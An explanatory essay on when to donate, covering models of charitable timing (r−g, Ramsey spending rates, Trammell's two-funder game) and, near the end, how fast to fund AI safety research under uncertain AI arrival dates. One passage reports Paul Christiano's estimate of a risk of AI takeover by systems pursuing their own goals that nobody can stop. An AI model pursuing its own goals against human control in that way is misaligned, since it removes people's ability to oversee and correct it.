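# Giving Now or Giving Later, and When to Spend Money on AI Safety

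## Why waiting can make a gift do more good

Anyone who plans to give money to charity has to decide when to give as well as where. A donor with $10,000 can give it this year, or invest it and give a larger sum in ten or fifty years. The largest foundations face the same choice. When the philosopher William MacAskill surveyed the subject in *When should an effective altruist donate?* in 2019, the foundation Good Ventures had potential assets of $11 billion and was giving away a little over $200 million a year, which left about 98% of the money unspent. MacAskill found very little academic work on timing. Much of the early debate took place on blogs, among people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time.

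That argument depends mainly on three quantities. The return, r, is the yearly growth rate of invested money after inflation. Growth, g, is the yearly growth rate of the world economy. The multiplier, M, is the good a gift does divided by the good the same sum would do if it grew along with the world economy, so a gift with M = 2 does twice as much good. A donor-advised fund, a legal device that also comes up often, is an account in which a donor commits money to charity now and chooses the recipients later.

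### The argument for giving at once

The benefits of a gift can also compound, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Give now or give later?* (2011). People who receive help become better able to help others, who then do the same. Karnofsky guessed that this "interest rate on empowering people" was higher than the rate a saver earns. Both rates exist because resources today can produce more resources tomorrow, but markets pay people to save and not to give, so donors should find more unmet need than savers do.

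Rates of return seem to support this. Equities earn about 5% a year after inflation, while the world's poorest people earn more than 20% on what they invest. MacAskill cites studies that put the return on unconditional cash transfers at 30–39%. At 5%, $1,000 becomes about $1,630 in ten years; at 20%, it becomes about $6,190. On these figures, keeping money in the stock market seems to do far less good than giving it to the very poor now.

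In *Giving now vs. later*, Paul Christiano (2013) disagreed with this argument. He accepted that the 20% return is real but argued that it does not last. Suppose a family spends a grant on a better roof and a stock of goods to sell. The family earns more and spends the extra at shops, on school fees and on a cousin's wedding. The shopkeeper and the cousin don't have an opportunity to earn 20%. With each round of spending, the benefits reach a wider group of people, until the donor has in effect contributed to "a representative basket of all human activities". From then on, the benefits grow at g.

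Christiano backed this up with a test. A class of investments can outgrow the world economy only if its return, multiplied by the share of gains reinvested in the same class, exceeds g. Suppose education returns 20% and a tenth of the gains go back into schooling. The product is 2%, below a g of 3%. Narrow classes like education fail the test because most of their gains go elsewhere. In a very broad class, like the whole American economy, the gains stay within it, but the return cannot be much higher than the market's.

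Two years later, a commenter called AGB objected under Wiblin (2015), *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later*, that the same reasoning applies to investing, because an investor whose returns beat growth for ever would end up owning everything. The difference is that an investor gets the gains back and can move them to whatever looks best next, whereas a donor cannot recall the extra income of a farmer in Kenya and reinvest it. Robert Wiblin, relaying an explanation from the economist Robin Hanson, accepted that the owner of an undisturbed fortune would come close to owning the world. In practice, heirs, wars, inflation and legal limits on trusts deplete fortunes first. This doesn't undermine the argument over a few decades, but it is a problem for anyone planning to invest for centuries.

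### The rule and a worked example

Suppose a donor has wealth W and cares about the total effect at some fixed later date H. The donor invests until year T and then gives everything. The result is

W · e^(rT) · M(T) · e^(g(H−T))

The first two terms are the donor's wealth after T years of investment. M(T) is the multiplier available in year T, and the last term is the growth of the gift's effects along with the world economy over the years that remain. To see whether a slightly later T is better, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to T. W and H drop out, which leaves

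r − g + M′(T)/M(T)

Waiting does more good as long as this is positive, so the donor should give now only if M is falling, in percentage terms, faster than r − g. The 20% return is a large part of why M is above 1, but it does not appear in the condition because the gift produces that burst of benefit whenever it is made. A year's delay means the money grows at r for one more year and at g for one less.

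Suppose r = 5%, g = 3% and M = 2, and a donor with $1,000 looks ahead 30 years. A gift today is worth $2,000 in baseline terms and grows to about $4,850. If the donor waits ten years, the $1,000 becomes $1,629, the gift is worth twice that, and twenty more years of growth bring it to about $5,880, which is 21% more than giving today. (These figures use annual compounding; continuous compounding gives 22%.) Waiting therefore does more good unless M falls below about 1.65 over the decade, a decline of 1.9% a year. Christiano doubted that many causes were deteriorating that fast, and thought aid to poor countries was "definitely not one of them".

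That last judgement is open to dispute. MacAskill points out that the number of people in extreme poverty fell from 1.9 billion to 1 billion in about two decades, and that richer people cost more to help. Wiblin calculated that if the best opportunities lose 2% of their cost-effectiveness each year, a later gift never does as much good as one made now. The difference between M falling by 1% a year and by 3% is enough to reverse the advice, and nobody has measured M nearly that precisely.

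If the numbers stay constant, the rule also oddly implies that no one should ever give. If saving your money for a year lets you save more lives, the same is true next year and every year after. A reader of Karnofsky's post called this the Keeler–Cretin paradox. Christiano replied that the numbers won't stay constant. He expected r and g to become equal and M to fall to 1 in the very long run, though both seemed to him a long way off.

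### How long waiting takes to win

Wiblin's post illustrated the dispute with a chart. He assumed growth of 3%, a return of 5% on business equity, and a cash transfer whose benefits grow by 20% in the first year. That rate then drops by two points a year until it reaches 4% in the ninth year, and it stays at 3% from then on. Compounded, these rates bring the gift's benefits to about 2.1 times what ordinary growth would have produced, which is close to the M = 2 of the example above. He estimated that the investor would take about 40 years to catch up.

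Carl Shulman, a researcher, pointed out in a comment that this was the wrong comparison. The 40-year line showed money that someone invests and never gives away. A donor who waits and then gives also gets the initial burst of growth, on a larger sum. In Wiblin's numbers, the benefits of a gift grow faster than 5% a year for eight years and slower after that. By year nine, a gift made today has grown to 2.75 times its original value. A gift made next year has had one year at 5% and eight years of rapid social growth, which brings it to 2.77 times, and it stays ahead from then on.

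The correction from 40 to 9 also shows that the best time to give depends heavily on when the donor stops counting benefits. Anyone who counts only the benefits of the next five years should give today, because a delay would push part of the burst of benefits past that cutoff. By Shulman's reasoning, a donor with a 40-year horizon should invest for 32 years and then give, which on Wiblin's figures does about 1.8 times as much good as giving at the start.

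### What if safe investments grow more slowly than the economy?

All of this assumes that r is larger than g. A reader of Christiano's post objected that world output grows at about 3% a year, while real interest rates are sometimes 1–2% and sometimes negative. The objection is right about safe assets. *The constraint on public debt when r < g but g < m* (Reis 2021) finds that the long-term interest rate on American government debt was below growth in almost every year of the past century, but that the return on productive capital stayed well above growth. *The Rate of Return on Everything* (Taylor 2019) reports the same split across the advanced economies since 1870: 1–3% on safe assets in most peacetime periods, 6–8% on risky ones, and an overall return on wealth about twice the growth rate.

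So the case rests on risky assets, and their record depends on the starting date. American equities have earned 6.6% a year since 1900 and American bonds 1.6%, according to figures Investment Officer took from the 2026 edition of a yearbook by the bank UBS. Global equities earned only 3.5% a year over the 25 years from the start of 2000, UBS reported. For growth, 3% is still a fair round number, since the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). With M = 2 at the start, the rule gives the following results for these returns.

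| Return used | r | Effect of waiting ten years (g = 3%) | M at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| American equities since 1900 | 6.6% | +41% | 1.42 |
| Christiano's figure for equities | 5% | +21% | 1.65 |
| Global equities since 2000 | 3.5% | +5% | 1.91 |
| American bonds since 1900 | 1.6% | −13% | 2.29 |

Economists often say a donor should not use the risky return, because the extra return on equities compensates investors for bearing losses at bad times. Olivier Blanchard's *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (2019), which concerns governments, treats the safe rate as the risk-adjusted return on capital, and so as the rate to compare with growth when judging the effect of lower investment. A small donor to a large cause can reasonably ignore this objection, because the size of one gift makes little difference to the cause and the average outcome is what matters. The objection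 is harder to dismiss for a foundation that supplies much of a field's budget. Its equities will fall in the same slump that makes other donors poorer and recipients needier, so its money tends to be scarce when it would do the most good. For such a donor, r − g may be close to zero or negative, and the case for waiting then has to come from a rising M.

In *If More Now, Less Later*, Hanson argued that the return need only be positive, not higher than growth, provided that future need is as great as present need. People who save show that they expect a saved dollar to help their future selves more than a spent one, even after counting the indirect benefits of spending. If a charity's recipients save anything, or could borrow more than they do, then by their own judgment a larger gift later would do more for their future selves. The weak point is the proviso about future need. Very poor people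 often cannot borrow at reasonable rates, which is much of the reason their investments return 20%, and Hanson concedes that donors might want to help them sooner. His argument also counts only what the recipients gain, so a donor who cares about the effects that spread to everyone else still needs r to exceed g.

### Four reasons to give now, and the donor-advised fund

Christiano listed four practical reasons against waiting. First, giving is a signal that encourages other donors and makes charities take a community more seriously than if it only promised to give. Second, a donor's priorities may change, and they may later decide to keep the money. Third, donors die, and it is very hard to build institutions that carry out their wishes afterwards. Fourth, tax systems favour people who give as they earn. American donors at the time could deduct gifts only against the same year's income,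 and only up to half of it.

He took these seriously and thought that donor-advised funds answered most of them. Once money is in such a fund, donors can't spend it on themselves. It gets the same tax treatment as an ordinary gift, and because the commitment is binding, it sends some of the same signal. The economist Eva Vivalt later took a similar position in *Give Later*, which recommends giving immediately to a fund that pays out in the future. But these funds charge an extra management fee, which Christiano estimated at about 0.6% a year. That is a lot when waiting gains only one or two percentage points a year, and in the worked example it cuts the ten-year gain from 21% to 14%.

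The hardest problem was the donor's death. Donor-advised funds avoid estate taxes and the 5% that American foundations must pay out each year, so in principle a donor could pass control to a like-minded successor, who could do the same. Christiano admitted that there are almost no successful historical examples of this. He thought this was weak evidence against the idea, arguing that few people had seriously tried, that modern communication makes it easier to find a successor with the same values, and that the present legal order may prove unusually stable. This is the least convincing part of the post. A fund can lose its purpose through value drift (a change in the aims of the people who run it), or a government can take its money. Later writers have tried to estimate the yearly risk of each.

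### Learning as the stronger reason to wait

Three months later, Christiano (2013) had mostly moved on from rates of return and argued in *The best reason to give later* that donors should wait because they would soon know much more. He wrote that researchers had rigorously assessed only a tiny fraction of charitable opportunities. Where they had looked closely, they had found large differences between the best opportunities and the rest, which were hard to see beforehand. Speculative work such as political advocacy probably varied at least as much. The opportunities effective altruists thought best were already several times more cost-effective than their earlier picks.

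In the rule, learning raises M, and can do so at a rate much higher than r − g. Christiano gave the example of a charity one-tenth as effective as what the donor expects to find in ten years. M would then rise by about 26% a year, and two percentage points of investment return would hardly matter by comparison. MacAskill came to a similar view because investing for thirty years at 5% multiplies a donation by 4.3, while social programmes can differ in cost-effectiveness by factors of tens or hundreds. The economist Philip Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, wrote that learning "should swamp all else" for broadly utilitarian donors.

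Waiting can do more good even when opportunities are getting worse on average. In MacAskill's toy example, the best option today is worth 1 per dollar and loses 20% of its value every year, but each year there is a 10% chance that an option worth 2 appears. A donor who holds the money for up to seven years has a 52% chance of seeing the better option, so the expected value of waiting is 1.04 per dollar, compared with 1 for giving today. This assumes that the money earns no interest and does no good if the better option never appears. The advantage is small enough that a slight yearly risk of losing the money would erase it.

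Donors can wait to learn more only if somebody pays for the learning. Christiano conceded that most of it would stop if every donor stopped giving. GiveWell had already said that its own research grew because donors followed its recommendations, and Karnofsky believed that having his own money at stake made him think harder. He preferred to give a set share of his income each year. Christiano answered that a small part of all giving produces most of the knowledge. Donors learn a good deal from evaluations of charities but very little from buying another batch of bednets. Christiano therefore exempted research that produces learning from the advice to wait, and he thought most of it was short of money.

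He saw two other plausible exceptions. One was movement building, because a young movement can grow quickly and bring in both money and researchers. Here a donor also comes closest to recapturing the gains, as an investor does. MacAskill, who co-founded the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, reports that, by its own lowest estimate, it raised $6 for top charities per dollar spent. The comparison with an investment holds only to the extent that the new donors share the old donor's aims. Christiano worried that they might not, because a movement that grows fast may lose its intellectual standards.

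The other exception was research on the impacts of artificial intelligence. Christiano wrote in June 2013 that a transition to machine intelligence would very likely come "sometime in the next few centuries". He thought early spending was justified by a modest chance that it would come much sooner, before philanthropists had caught up. Even here, he mainly wanted strategic work that would show whether to invest more heavily later.

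His view of the dates has changed a great deal. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant a takeover by AI systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can stop. Days later he put the risk over the following year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence in that year unless the industry slowed down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen. This is not the exact opposite of his earlier statement, which gave an outer limit for the arrival of machine intelligence, because the later remark concerns a disaster that might follow that arrival. The later remark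 was also not about donations, and he did not say that he had changed his mind about saving. But a donor who accepted the 10% figure, and who thought a takeover would make saved money useless, would be weighing a 10% chance of losing everything this year against the two points gained by waiting in the worked example.

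## How a patient donor should spend when other donors are less patient

The r − g rule assumes that a gift is too small to affect what the next gift achieves. That can't be true of a foundation that pays for most of a field, because its tenth million buys less than its first. Economists usually analyse such a funder with a model that Frank Ramsey published in 1928. In this model, the funder can avoid the Keeler–Cretin paradox by spending part of the money each year and investing the rest.

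### The spending rate for a single funder

Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, sets out the size of that slice for a funder who pays for a cause alone:

spending rate = r − (r − δ)/η

The spending rate is the share of remaining capital that the funder gives away each year, and r is the return. The discount rate, δ, is pure time preference (caring less about a benefit only because it comes later) plus the yearly chance that the money becomes useless. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", and a donor who agrees sets δ equal to that yearly chance alone. η measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as spending in the same period rises. When η = 1, the logarithmic case, doubling the year's spending always adds the same amount of good, whether it goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million.

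With η = 1, the logarithmic case, the formula becomes r − (r − δ), which equals δ. A funder with a discount rate of 0.5% should then spend 0.5% of the fund each year, whatever the market returns. A higher return makes saved money grow faster, but it also makes the future funder richer, so each extra dollar does less, and in this case the two effects cancel.

For other values of η, the return matters a good deal. With r = 5% and δ = 0.5%, η = 2 gives a spending rate of 2.75%. With η = 0.5 the formula gives −4%, so no best plan exists. The paradox returns because the returns to spending diminish so slowly that waiting one more year always looks better.

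### Why other people's impatience matters

The case for very long waits comes mainly from Philip Trammell, who explained it in a podcast episode (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020). Investment returns are high partly because most investors are impatient. Suppose people are getting richer, so that raising someone's wellbeing by a given amount costs 4% more each year, and investors demand a 6% return. The extra two percentage points compensate investors for their impatience. A patient donor doesn't need that compensation, and can buy about 2% more wellbeing for each year they wait.

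Land leases show the same thing. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so someone who buys the land and sells the lease gets the use of it from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of the purchase price.

Trammell also worked out an extreme case in which poverty disappears and the only people left to help are ordinary investors in rich countries, who get 2% richer every year. After 279 years, they would be about 250 times richer than such investors are now, but a fund growing at 4.4% a year would be 165,000 times larger. On his figures, giving them the fund would then do slightly more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. He offered this as the worst case for waiting, and it assumes that an extra dollar still does some good for people that rich.

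### Trammell's two funders

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies what happens when funders of the same public good differ in patience. A public good benefits everyone who cares about it, regardless of who pays. Each funder has a fixed budget and decides only when to spend it. Earlier work on such games nearly always assumed that all players had the same discount rate, but Trammell found that even a slight difference in rates changes the result.

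He starts with a benchmark in which one funder cares only about their own giving, and so follows their preferred schedule whatever anyone else does. The other funder cares about total spending, takes the first funder's schedule as given, and adjusts their own spending to bring the total closer to what they prefer.

In the next version, both funders care about total spending and commit to their schedules at the same time. If both are paying in the same two years and the balance between the years suits the impatient funder, the patient one will think the second year is underfunded and move money into it. The impatient funder will then think the second year has too much and move money back to the first. Both have reason to keep moving money until the impatient funder pays for all the early years and the patient funder pays for all the later ones.

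This game has a single equilibrium, and it is inefficient because both funders would prefer a different schedule. Spending is too low around the handover. Moving a little money there from the distant future would help the impatient funder and barely hurt the patient one, while moving a little there from the first years would help the patient funder and barely hurt the impatient one.

Trammell then lets the impatient funder commit first. She can spend faster than she otherwise would, because she knows the patient funder will not leave the later years unfunded and so will have to start spending sooner. This case also has a single, inefficient equilibrium, but the impatient funder now has a first-mover advantage.

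The last version is a dynamic game, in which both funders can adjust at any moment in response to everything contributed so far. This lets them make bargains and punish whoever breaks them. The patient funder might share the early costs for as long as the impatient one keeps saving. The game has many equilibria, some efficient and some not. Real funders are closest to this version. That weakens the advice to give nothing for decades, because a clean handover from the impatient funder to the patient one is only one possible outcome.

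### A worked example

The following illustration uses the simultaneous game with η = 1. Call the impatient funder i and the patient one p, and write B for their budgets. The impatient funder spreads Bi over the years up to T. From then on the patient funder spends δp of the remaining fund each year. Total spending cannot jump at T, because if it did, one of them would gain by moving money across the gap. That condition gives

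T = ln(1 + (δi/δp)(Bi/Bp))/δi

Suppose δi = 5%, δp = 0.5%, the return is 5%, and each funder starts with $100 million. The impatient funder spends $5.5 million a year and runs out after 48 years. The patient funder spends nothing until then, and its fund grows to $1.1 billion. It then starts spending 0.5% of the fund a year, which is also $5.5 million at first and rises by 4.5% a year.

| Patient budget compared with the impatient one | Years before the patient funder starts | Good done by a dollar held until then, compared with a dollar spent at once |
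|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 500 times |
| 10% | 92 | 64 times |
| Equal | 48 | 8.7 times |
| Ten times as large | 14 | 1.9 times |

The last column measures the good done using the patient donor's own discount rate, so it already accounts for the risk of losing the money. A small patient donor gains most from waiting because, when impatient donors control nearly all the money, the early years are already well funded by the patient donor's standards, and one more dollar there adds little. Trammell proves more generally that the patient donor's gain from acting patiently, compared with spending at a higher discount rate, grows without limit as their share of the money approaches zero.

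His own estimate for equal budgets is close to the one in the table. In a comment on *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, he put the wait at "about fifty years" if the cause has one other funder, who is as impatient as people tend to be and starts with the same amount. The match is partly luck, since he described the patient funder as "perfectly patient", and in the logarithmic formula a δp of zero means waiting forever. For a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general, the other funders' budget is most of the world's wealth, and he suggested a wait of roughly a thousand years. He added that such a fund would probably never reach that point, though he still thought the policy had the highest expected value.

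A patient donor can also pay less patient donors to delay their spending. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020), the patient donor often does best to invest everything until rich enough to offer such a subsidy. A simple subsidy is a promise to match whatever others spend on the cause in twenty years' time.

The advice for small donors is to save everything if they think a cause's other funders are spending too fast, and to give as much as possible now if they think those funders are spending too slowly. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that giving a fixed share of income each year, which Karnofsky preferred, is "almost certainly wrong". But he also thought that a large funder such as Open Philanthropy would often cancel out a small donor's choice by spending an extra dollar for each dollar the donor saved, in which case the timing hardly matters.

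### The case against payout minimums

Around 2020, donor-advised funds held nearly $150 billion, and the 5% payout rule for American foundations did not apply to them. Critics accused the funds' donors of hoarding. In June 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which would have imposed payout requirements on these funds too.

Trammell's model explains the hoard more charitably, as a sensible response by patient donors who think everyone else is spending too fast. A fund that earns 5% a year and must pay out at least 5% cannot grow, so the small donor in the table's first row could not build up money for the years when it would do the most good. Trammell calculates that the fraction of its budget such a donor would give up to escape an impatient schedule approaches 100% as the donor's share of total funding shrinks.

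This counts the loss from the patient donor's point of view. A legislator who gives more weight to people alive now, or who worries about the power of very large endowments, can accept the model and still vote for the minimum payout. The model also takes budgets as fixed, so it cannot show whether a payout rule would make people give less in the first place.

### How large is the discount rate?

The waiting times above depend heavily on a patient discount rate of 0.5%. Dickens tried to estimate this rate by adding up the risks that saved money would never serve its purpose. Published guesses about human extinction implied a yearly risk between 0.0013% and 0.26%. He found that governments had carried out nationwide expropriations in two of 23 major countries since 1900, Russia and China. This gave a risk of 0.05% a year, which he doubled to allow for seizures aimed at particular owners. For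 the risk that an institution fails or drifts from its purpose, he had little beyond Trammell's guess of 0.5%. Individuals are much less reliable. Surveys of people who had promised to give suggested that about 10% stop each year, which strengthens the case for a donor-advised fund.

Advanced AI was the largest and least certain item, ranging from 0.1% to 2.97% a year. Dickens included both extinction and an outcome so good that nobody needs donations. The upper figure came from a 2020 forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2043, a date that now looks late.

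Extinction threatens every funder, not just one fund as value drift does, so it raises both discount rates in the formula. Adding 3% to each shortens the wait from 48 years to 15 when the budgets are equal, and from 138 years to 68 for a donor with 1% of the other's budget. Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a similar distinction in a model of human impatience. People can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but they cannot hedge against extinction, so the discount rate has to include it. A donor can likewise name a successor, but that doesn't help if humanity goes extinct.

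Trammell's reply to the extinction point is that if everyone knows there is a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, investors will demand an extra 1% return, which compensates the patient donor for the risk. He granted that this might fail in practice, and suggested that interest rates did not rise much during the Cuban missile crisis because people did not know how dangerous it was. The reply is also weaker in the logarithmic case, because the return appears in neither the single funder's spending rate nor the formula for T, so a higher return does not offset a higher risk. The compensation helps a donor who is too small to affect the value of later gifts much more than it helps a large one.

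His argument about uncertainty is stronger. Suppose a fund's yearly risk of failure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Its chance of lasting 200 years is then about 42%. If the risk were known to be 1.05%, the average of those two rates, the chance would be only about 12%. Most of the value of waiting comes from the possibility that the risk is low, so not knowing the rate is a reason to save more.

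Dickens later tried another method in *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, which starts from the discount rate people typically use and derives the one a philanthropist should use. People's typical rate can be observed, whereas the risks of catastrophe and drift are mostly guesswork.

### Do old endowments survive?

Trammell based his 0.5% on what he called a cursory look at foundations and institutions of the past thousand years. Those with clear aims and a plan to last seemed to keep to their purpose for about 200 years. Medieval religious orders, for example, often began with vows of poverty but had palaces two centuries later. Reformers then broke away to restore the original ideals, but the old order kept the money.

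Attempts to let money compound for centuries have mostly disappointed. Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest over a few hundred years. Trammell recalled that Philadelphia spent its share after about a century and Boston kept its share in low-return bonds. A man named Holdeen set up a trust to enrich his descendants in a thousand years. His children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would end up owning the world, and the judge gave them the money. The trustees of Wellington Burt's estate held his fortune for most of a century. The American economy grew over that time and there was no seizure or scandal, but one critic estimates that the trustees still lost about three-quarters of the fortune's real value.

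The most impressive cases are the waqfs, charitable endowments under Islamic law that their founders meant to last forever. By Trammell's recollection, they came to own between a tenth and about a quarter of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. They still hold hardly any of that wealth. Critics conclude that permanent endowments don't work, and add that temples, monasteries and clan estates with the same ambition failed in the same way.

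Trammell answers that these failures were not independent. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that conquest wipes out every endowment in a region. Any one endowment then has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If someone splits it into a billion tiny endowments and a conqueror takes them all, the chance of survival will appear to have been below one in a billion, although the yearly risk has not changed. The arithmetic is right, so the disappearance of the waqfs is compatible with a low yearly risk, but it is also compatible with a high one. If a few conquests and revolutions caused most of the failures, history contains only a few independent tests of the yearly risk, and 0.5% is still a guess.

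Even a fund that survives may not do what its founder wanted. The Catholic Church has lasted, but it promotes quite different things than it did in the eleventh century. ScotsCare, by contrast, has kept to its mission of helping poor Scots in London for some 400 years, but there may now be too few of them to spend all its money on.

### Bouchard's two objections

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, initially sets aside these historical questions to ask what the recipients would want. Suppose a donor has $10 billion and markets return 7%. The donor could put the money in an index fund for a century and then give poor people $8.68 trillion. But if poor people received the $10 billion today, they could make the same investment and end up with the same sum. If they would rather spend the money on food and medicine, that suggests spending benefits them more. Bouchard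 asks whether they would thank a foundation that took half their income and invested it for twenty years.

A reply in the comments, evidently from Trammell, says that his argument depends on rejecting this appeal to preferences. It says that people discount their own futures and care less about their descendants than about themselves, whereas a donor should do what is best for all of them together, which requires more patience than the present generation would choose. The disagreement is therefore partly moral. Someone who thinks aid should follow the wishes of the people it is for will side with Bouchard, and the two-funder model gives no reason not to. But the people who would gain from waiting have no say in the matter, which will concern anyone who counts a person born in 2100 equally.

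The other objection is that saving a life may cost much more later. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1,818,000 lives now. If in a century the poorest countries are as rich as the United States is today, and saving a life there costs $7.5 million, the $8.68 trillion would save 1,157,000 lives, or 36% fewer.

For this to hold, the cost of saving a life has to rise by about 7.5% a year for a hundred years, slightly faster than the assumed 7% return. If the final cost were below about $4.8 million, waiting would save more lives. Bouchard concedes that the comparison is very sensitive to such assumptions. But assuming a 7% return favours waiting. At the 5% that Christiano used, the fund would save only about 175,000 lives, a tenth as many as giving now. The objection is strong against saving to fund the same health programmes in the same countries later, but weaker against a donor who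 is free to spend on whatever problem turns out to be most serious, which is what Trammell has in mind.

In the comments, Bouchard also objected more broadly that a case for waiting shouldn't rest on numbers nobody can justify. If one person puts the yearly risk of failure at 0.5% and another at 5%, no evidence settles who is right. Bouchard also thought governments would almost certainly ban such funds once they became large. Trammell had already conceded to Wiblin and colleagues that a growing fund might be seized, and suggested that many donors with separate funds would be a less tempting target than a single very large one.

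### Building a community as an investment

Like Christiano, Trammell counts some movement building as investment, but only under two conditions. The recruits must be willing to wait or to recruit others in turn, because the compounding stops if they all spend their money next year. Their money must also do much more good than it would have done if they hadn't been recruited. Trammell suspects that people overestimate the returns to movement building, because the easiest people to recruit are often those who were about to do something similar anyway.

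Robert Wiblin objected that a group that spent nearly everything on its own growth would look like a Ponzi scheme, and that outsiders would be right to distrust it. Trammell answered that this growth would end, because a large enough group does best to start spending, and that some spending along the way is worthwhile because the group learns from it. This is a fair answer as economics, but it does less to reassure a newcomer, who can't tell a patient movement from one that will never deliver.

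Patience about the long-term future does not settle whether to save today. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively advises spending over saving at current margins, both for people who think the next few decades are decisive and for those who expect their influence to come much later. If anything, it favours saving slightly more for the first group than for the second.

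In 2020 Trammell guessed that effective altruists were spending about 5% of their assets a year, which he thought was a little high. But he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance that within five years he would regret having advised people to save more. He also made an exception for anyone who expected AI to transform society within about a decade. He said such a person had a brief and important opportunity to spend and shouldn't miss it.

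His research motivated the creation of the Patient Philanthropy Fund, according to Forethought's profile *Philip Trammell*, which now describes him as an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford who studies growth and AI. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, set up the fund for donors who want their money to keep growing after they die. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which draws on market data published in 2025, still lists the fund as an option alongside setting up one's own trust or foundation, and warns that each option has its own risks.

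## How fast to spend when the arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain

Trammell's exception for people who expect AI to transform society within a decade matters most to donors who fund AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Any money they have not spent when such AI arrives may be worthless. Research also takes time, so a grant made a month before it arrives buys very little. But nobody knows the date, and a donor who spends everything by 2029 has nothing left if advanced AI arrives in 2040.

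### A constant yearly chance of arrival

Suppose AI has the same chance h of arriving each year, money loses all its value when it does, and the donor has no other reason to discount. Research that the donor pays for in year t helps only if AI has not arrived by then, which has probability e^(−ht). So h replaces the discount rate δ in the formula for a single funder, and when η = 1 the donor should spend a share h of the remaining money each year.

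A 50% chance of arrival within seven years means h = (ln 2)/7, or about 10% a year. A median of 20 years gives 3.5%, and a median of three years gives 23%.

A funder who thinks AI is as likely as not to arrive within seven years may still have reason to spend only 10% of the remaining money each year, because there is also a one-in-four chance that AI takes more than 14 years, and the later years need funding too. The drawback is that, if the money earns nothing, about half of it is still unspent after seven years and would be wasted if AI arrived then.

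Research delays don't change the best spending rate here. Suppose every project takes two years to produce anything useful. A gift then helps only if AI doesn't arrive in those two years, which lowers the expected value of every gift by the same 18% and leaves the best rate at 10% a year. The delay matters much more when the donor knows the date. If AI will certainly arrive in five years, spending evenly means giving 20% of the budget each year. With a two-year delay, the last useful gift comes in year three, so the donor has to give 33% a year.

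### When leftover money still has value

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) treats all donors to AI safety as one fund that decides once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. The date AI will arrive and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both uncertain. Each follows a log-normal distribution, in which a value at least twice the median is as likely as one at most half the median. If the fund has paid for enough research by the time AI arrives, the benefit is the logarithm of its remaining money. Otherwise, everyone dies and the benefit is zero. The best plan maximises the expected benefit over two centuries.

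Surveys at the time put the median arrival date of advanced AI near 2050. For that date, the best plan is to spend nothing while AI is very unlikely, raise spending to about 3% of the fund a year within a few decades of the median, and slow down if the median passes without AI. If the median is a hundred years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is ten years away, the best rate is just 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. With the same ten-year median, the rate would be 7% if AI had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hadn't arrived yet.

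The rates are low largely because leftover money is very useful in this model. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave it no value, and the fund then spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it at once. He worried that this made the question trivial, since a fund that can buy only safety research should obviously buy a lot of it. A reader answered that donors could split their money into a safety fund and a fund for everything else, and spend each at its own pace. The reader has a point, because the earlier draft's assumption fits a foundation that has set aside a safety budget and has no use for what is left over. The published rates are too low for such a foundation.

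People disagree about whether money would keep its value after advanced AI arrives. ScienceMon, a biologist who had pledged to give to charity, argued in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025) that superintelligence would leave either no donors alive by 2040 or nobody who badly needed their help. Both outcomes favour giving to global health now. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might instead replace almost all human labour and raise returns to capital. Billions of people could then be without work or savings, and a donor who had saved could help a great many of them. Tristan Cook thought capital would more likely be useless, because the most likely outcome was human disempowerment or extinction, and even a good outcome would probably look nothing like the world today.

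The model also assumes that money can be turned into research instantly and at any scale. When a reader asked about people instead of money, Dickens ran the model with a 20% yearly return on recruiting and training. The best plan was then to only recruit and train until 2050, the median date for AI's arrival. A community that followed this plan would have a 50% chance of having done no direct research when AI arrived. Dickens said that short timelines might call for faster spending if the model were correct, but that it is not.

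### Turning money into research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, gave leftover money no value and modelled the research in much more detail. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board.) One funder controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder divides spending between research and influence and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the degree of control over AI development, through personal contacts or through laws. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the two stocks change each year as follows:

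research gained = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

influence gained = (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × c − 25% of existing influence

Doubling the research budget produces only 23% more new research that year, and doubling the influence budget produces 15% more new influence. Research slowly goes out of date as AI methods change. Influence has a half-life of under three years, because new developers overtake the ones the funder knows. The factor c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook guessed that c had fallen to 0.6 by 2022 and would eventually reach 0.02 as more groups competed to influence the same companies.

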